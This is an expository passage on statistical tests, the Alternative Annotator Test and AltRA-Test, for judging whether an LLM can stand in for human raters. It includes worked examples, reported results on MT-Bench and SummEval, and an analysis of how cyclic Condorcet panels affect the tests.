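*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents a formal test that also leaves out one rater at a time. The test checks whether an LLM represents a panel about as well as one of the panel's own members does. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items.

1. Leave out one rater.
2. For each item, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same answer as the judge, and the share who gave the same answer as the left-out rater.
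3. Count how often the judge's share is at least as high as the left-out rater's, and how often the left-out rater's is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether the judge's rate is significantly higher than the rater's rate minus a margin.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

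For example, suppose three raters choose A, A and B, and the judge chooses A. If the third rater is left out, the other two both agree with the judge and disagree with the third rater, so the judge wins. If the first rater is left out, the other two disagree with each other, and the judge and the first rater each match one of them, so they tie.

Calderon and colleagues allow the margin because an LLM costs less than a person. They set it at 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowdworkers. Passing therefore means that the judge is not much worse than the people it would replace. For example, if a judge does as well as a left-out expert on 75% of items, and the expert does as well as the judge on 85%, the judge can still pass if there are enough items.

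On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six LLMs passed the test with some prompting method. None passed on MT-Bench, even though GPT-4o matched the majority of the expert raters 68% of the time. Two experts agreed with each other only 66% of the time, so GPT-4o would have been good enough by the usual benchmark of agreement between people.

One reason for the failure is that MT-Bench provided little data. The sample had 120 comparisons with an average of about two raters each, so leaving one rater out usually left only one other to compare with. Calderon and colleagues note that high disagreement among raters also makes a pass less likely. The failure therefore means that the data didn't show GPT-4o was good enough to replace the experts, not that it was worse than them.

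On SummEval, no LLM passed without examples, but two usually passed after seeing four examples of the experts' scores. A pass applies only to the panel used in the test. SummEval's crowdworkers barely agreed with its experts, so a judge that could replace an expert might not be able to replace a crowdworker.

### When people agree with a judge as much as with each other

The original test does not work on many datasets because different people labelled different items. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) adapted it for such data in *AltRA-Test*. Their method repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's label, and compares agreement among the labels before and after the replacement. The LLM passes if the replacement does not significantly lower agreement.

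If three raters are each right 80% of the time, pairs of them agree 68% of the time on average. Replacing one rater with a judge that is 90% accurate raises agreement to 74% in two of the three pairs and the average to 72%, so the judge passes easily. A judge that shared the raters' errors would also pass, even if it were less accurate.

LLMs passed this test in about half of the set-ups that Omar and colleagues tried with real data, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task. In the set-ups where they passed, people agreed with each other at most slightly more than they agreed with the LLM.

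In other cases, LLM judges fall short of the human benchmark. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from a very small language model. The correlation between two people's scores averaged 0.967, far higher than in the other panels described so far. The average human scores correlated at only 0.275 with those of Llama 3 8B and 0.340 with those of Qwen2.5 7B. Noise in the human scores cannot explain such a large gap. Both judges were small but very consistent, giving an answer the same score all three times in 97.3% and 92.3% of cases respectively.

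### Cyclic panels and the replacement tests

Calderon and colleagues proved that a judge that always gives the panel's majority answer does at least as well as every left-out rater on every item. If the majority's choices form a cycle, a judge that is optimal in this sense can be cyclic too.

However, the test does not necessarily penalise a judge for ranking the answers consistently. With three raters and two options, a judge loses to a left-out rater only if all three raters agree and the judge contradicts them. When the raters split two to one, a judge that sides with the minority ties with whichever rater is left out. If that rater belongs to the majority, the other two disagree, so the judge and the left-out rater each match one of them. If that rater is the dissenter, the judge has given the same answer.

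In Condorcet's panel, every pair splits two to one, so no judge can lose:

| Judge | Against rater 1 | Against rater 2 | Against rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the majority cycle | 1 win, 2 ties | 1 win, 2 ties | 1 win, 2 ties |
| Copies rater 1's order | 3 ties | 1 win, 2 ties | 1 win, 2 ties |
| Contradicts the majority on every pair | 3 ties | 3 ties | 3 ties |

The first and third judges are cyclic in opposite directions, and the second is transitive. The test's margin favours a judge that ties, so all three could pass if a dataset consisted mainly of such panels.

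The version for mixed panels has a similar limitation. In the large population with Condorcet's three orders, two people agree 56% of the time, and so do a person and a judge that uses one of those orders. Replacing a person with that judge leaves agreement unchanged, and replacing a person with the majority judge raises it, so both judges pass. The majority judge scores higher even though its choices form a cycle and cannot produce a ranking.
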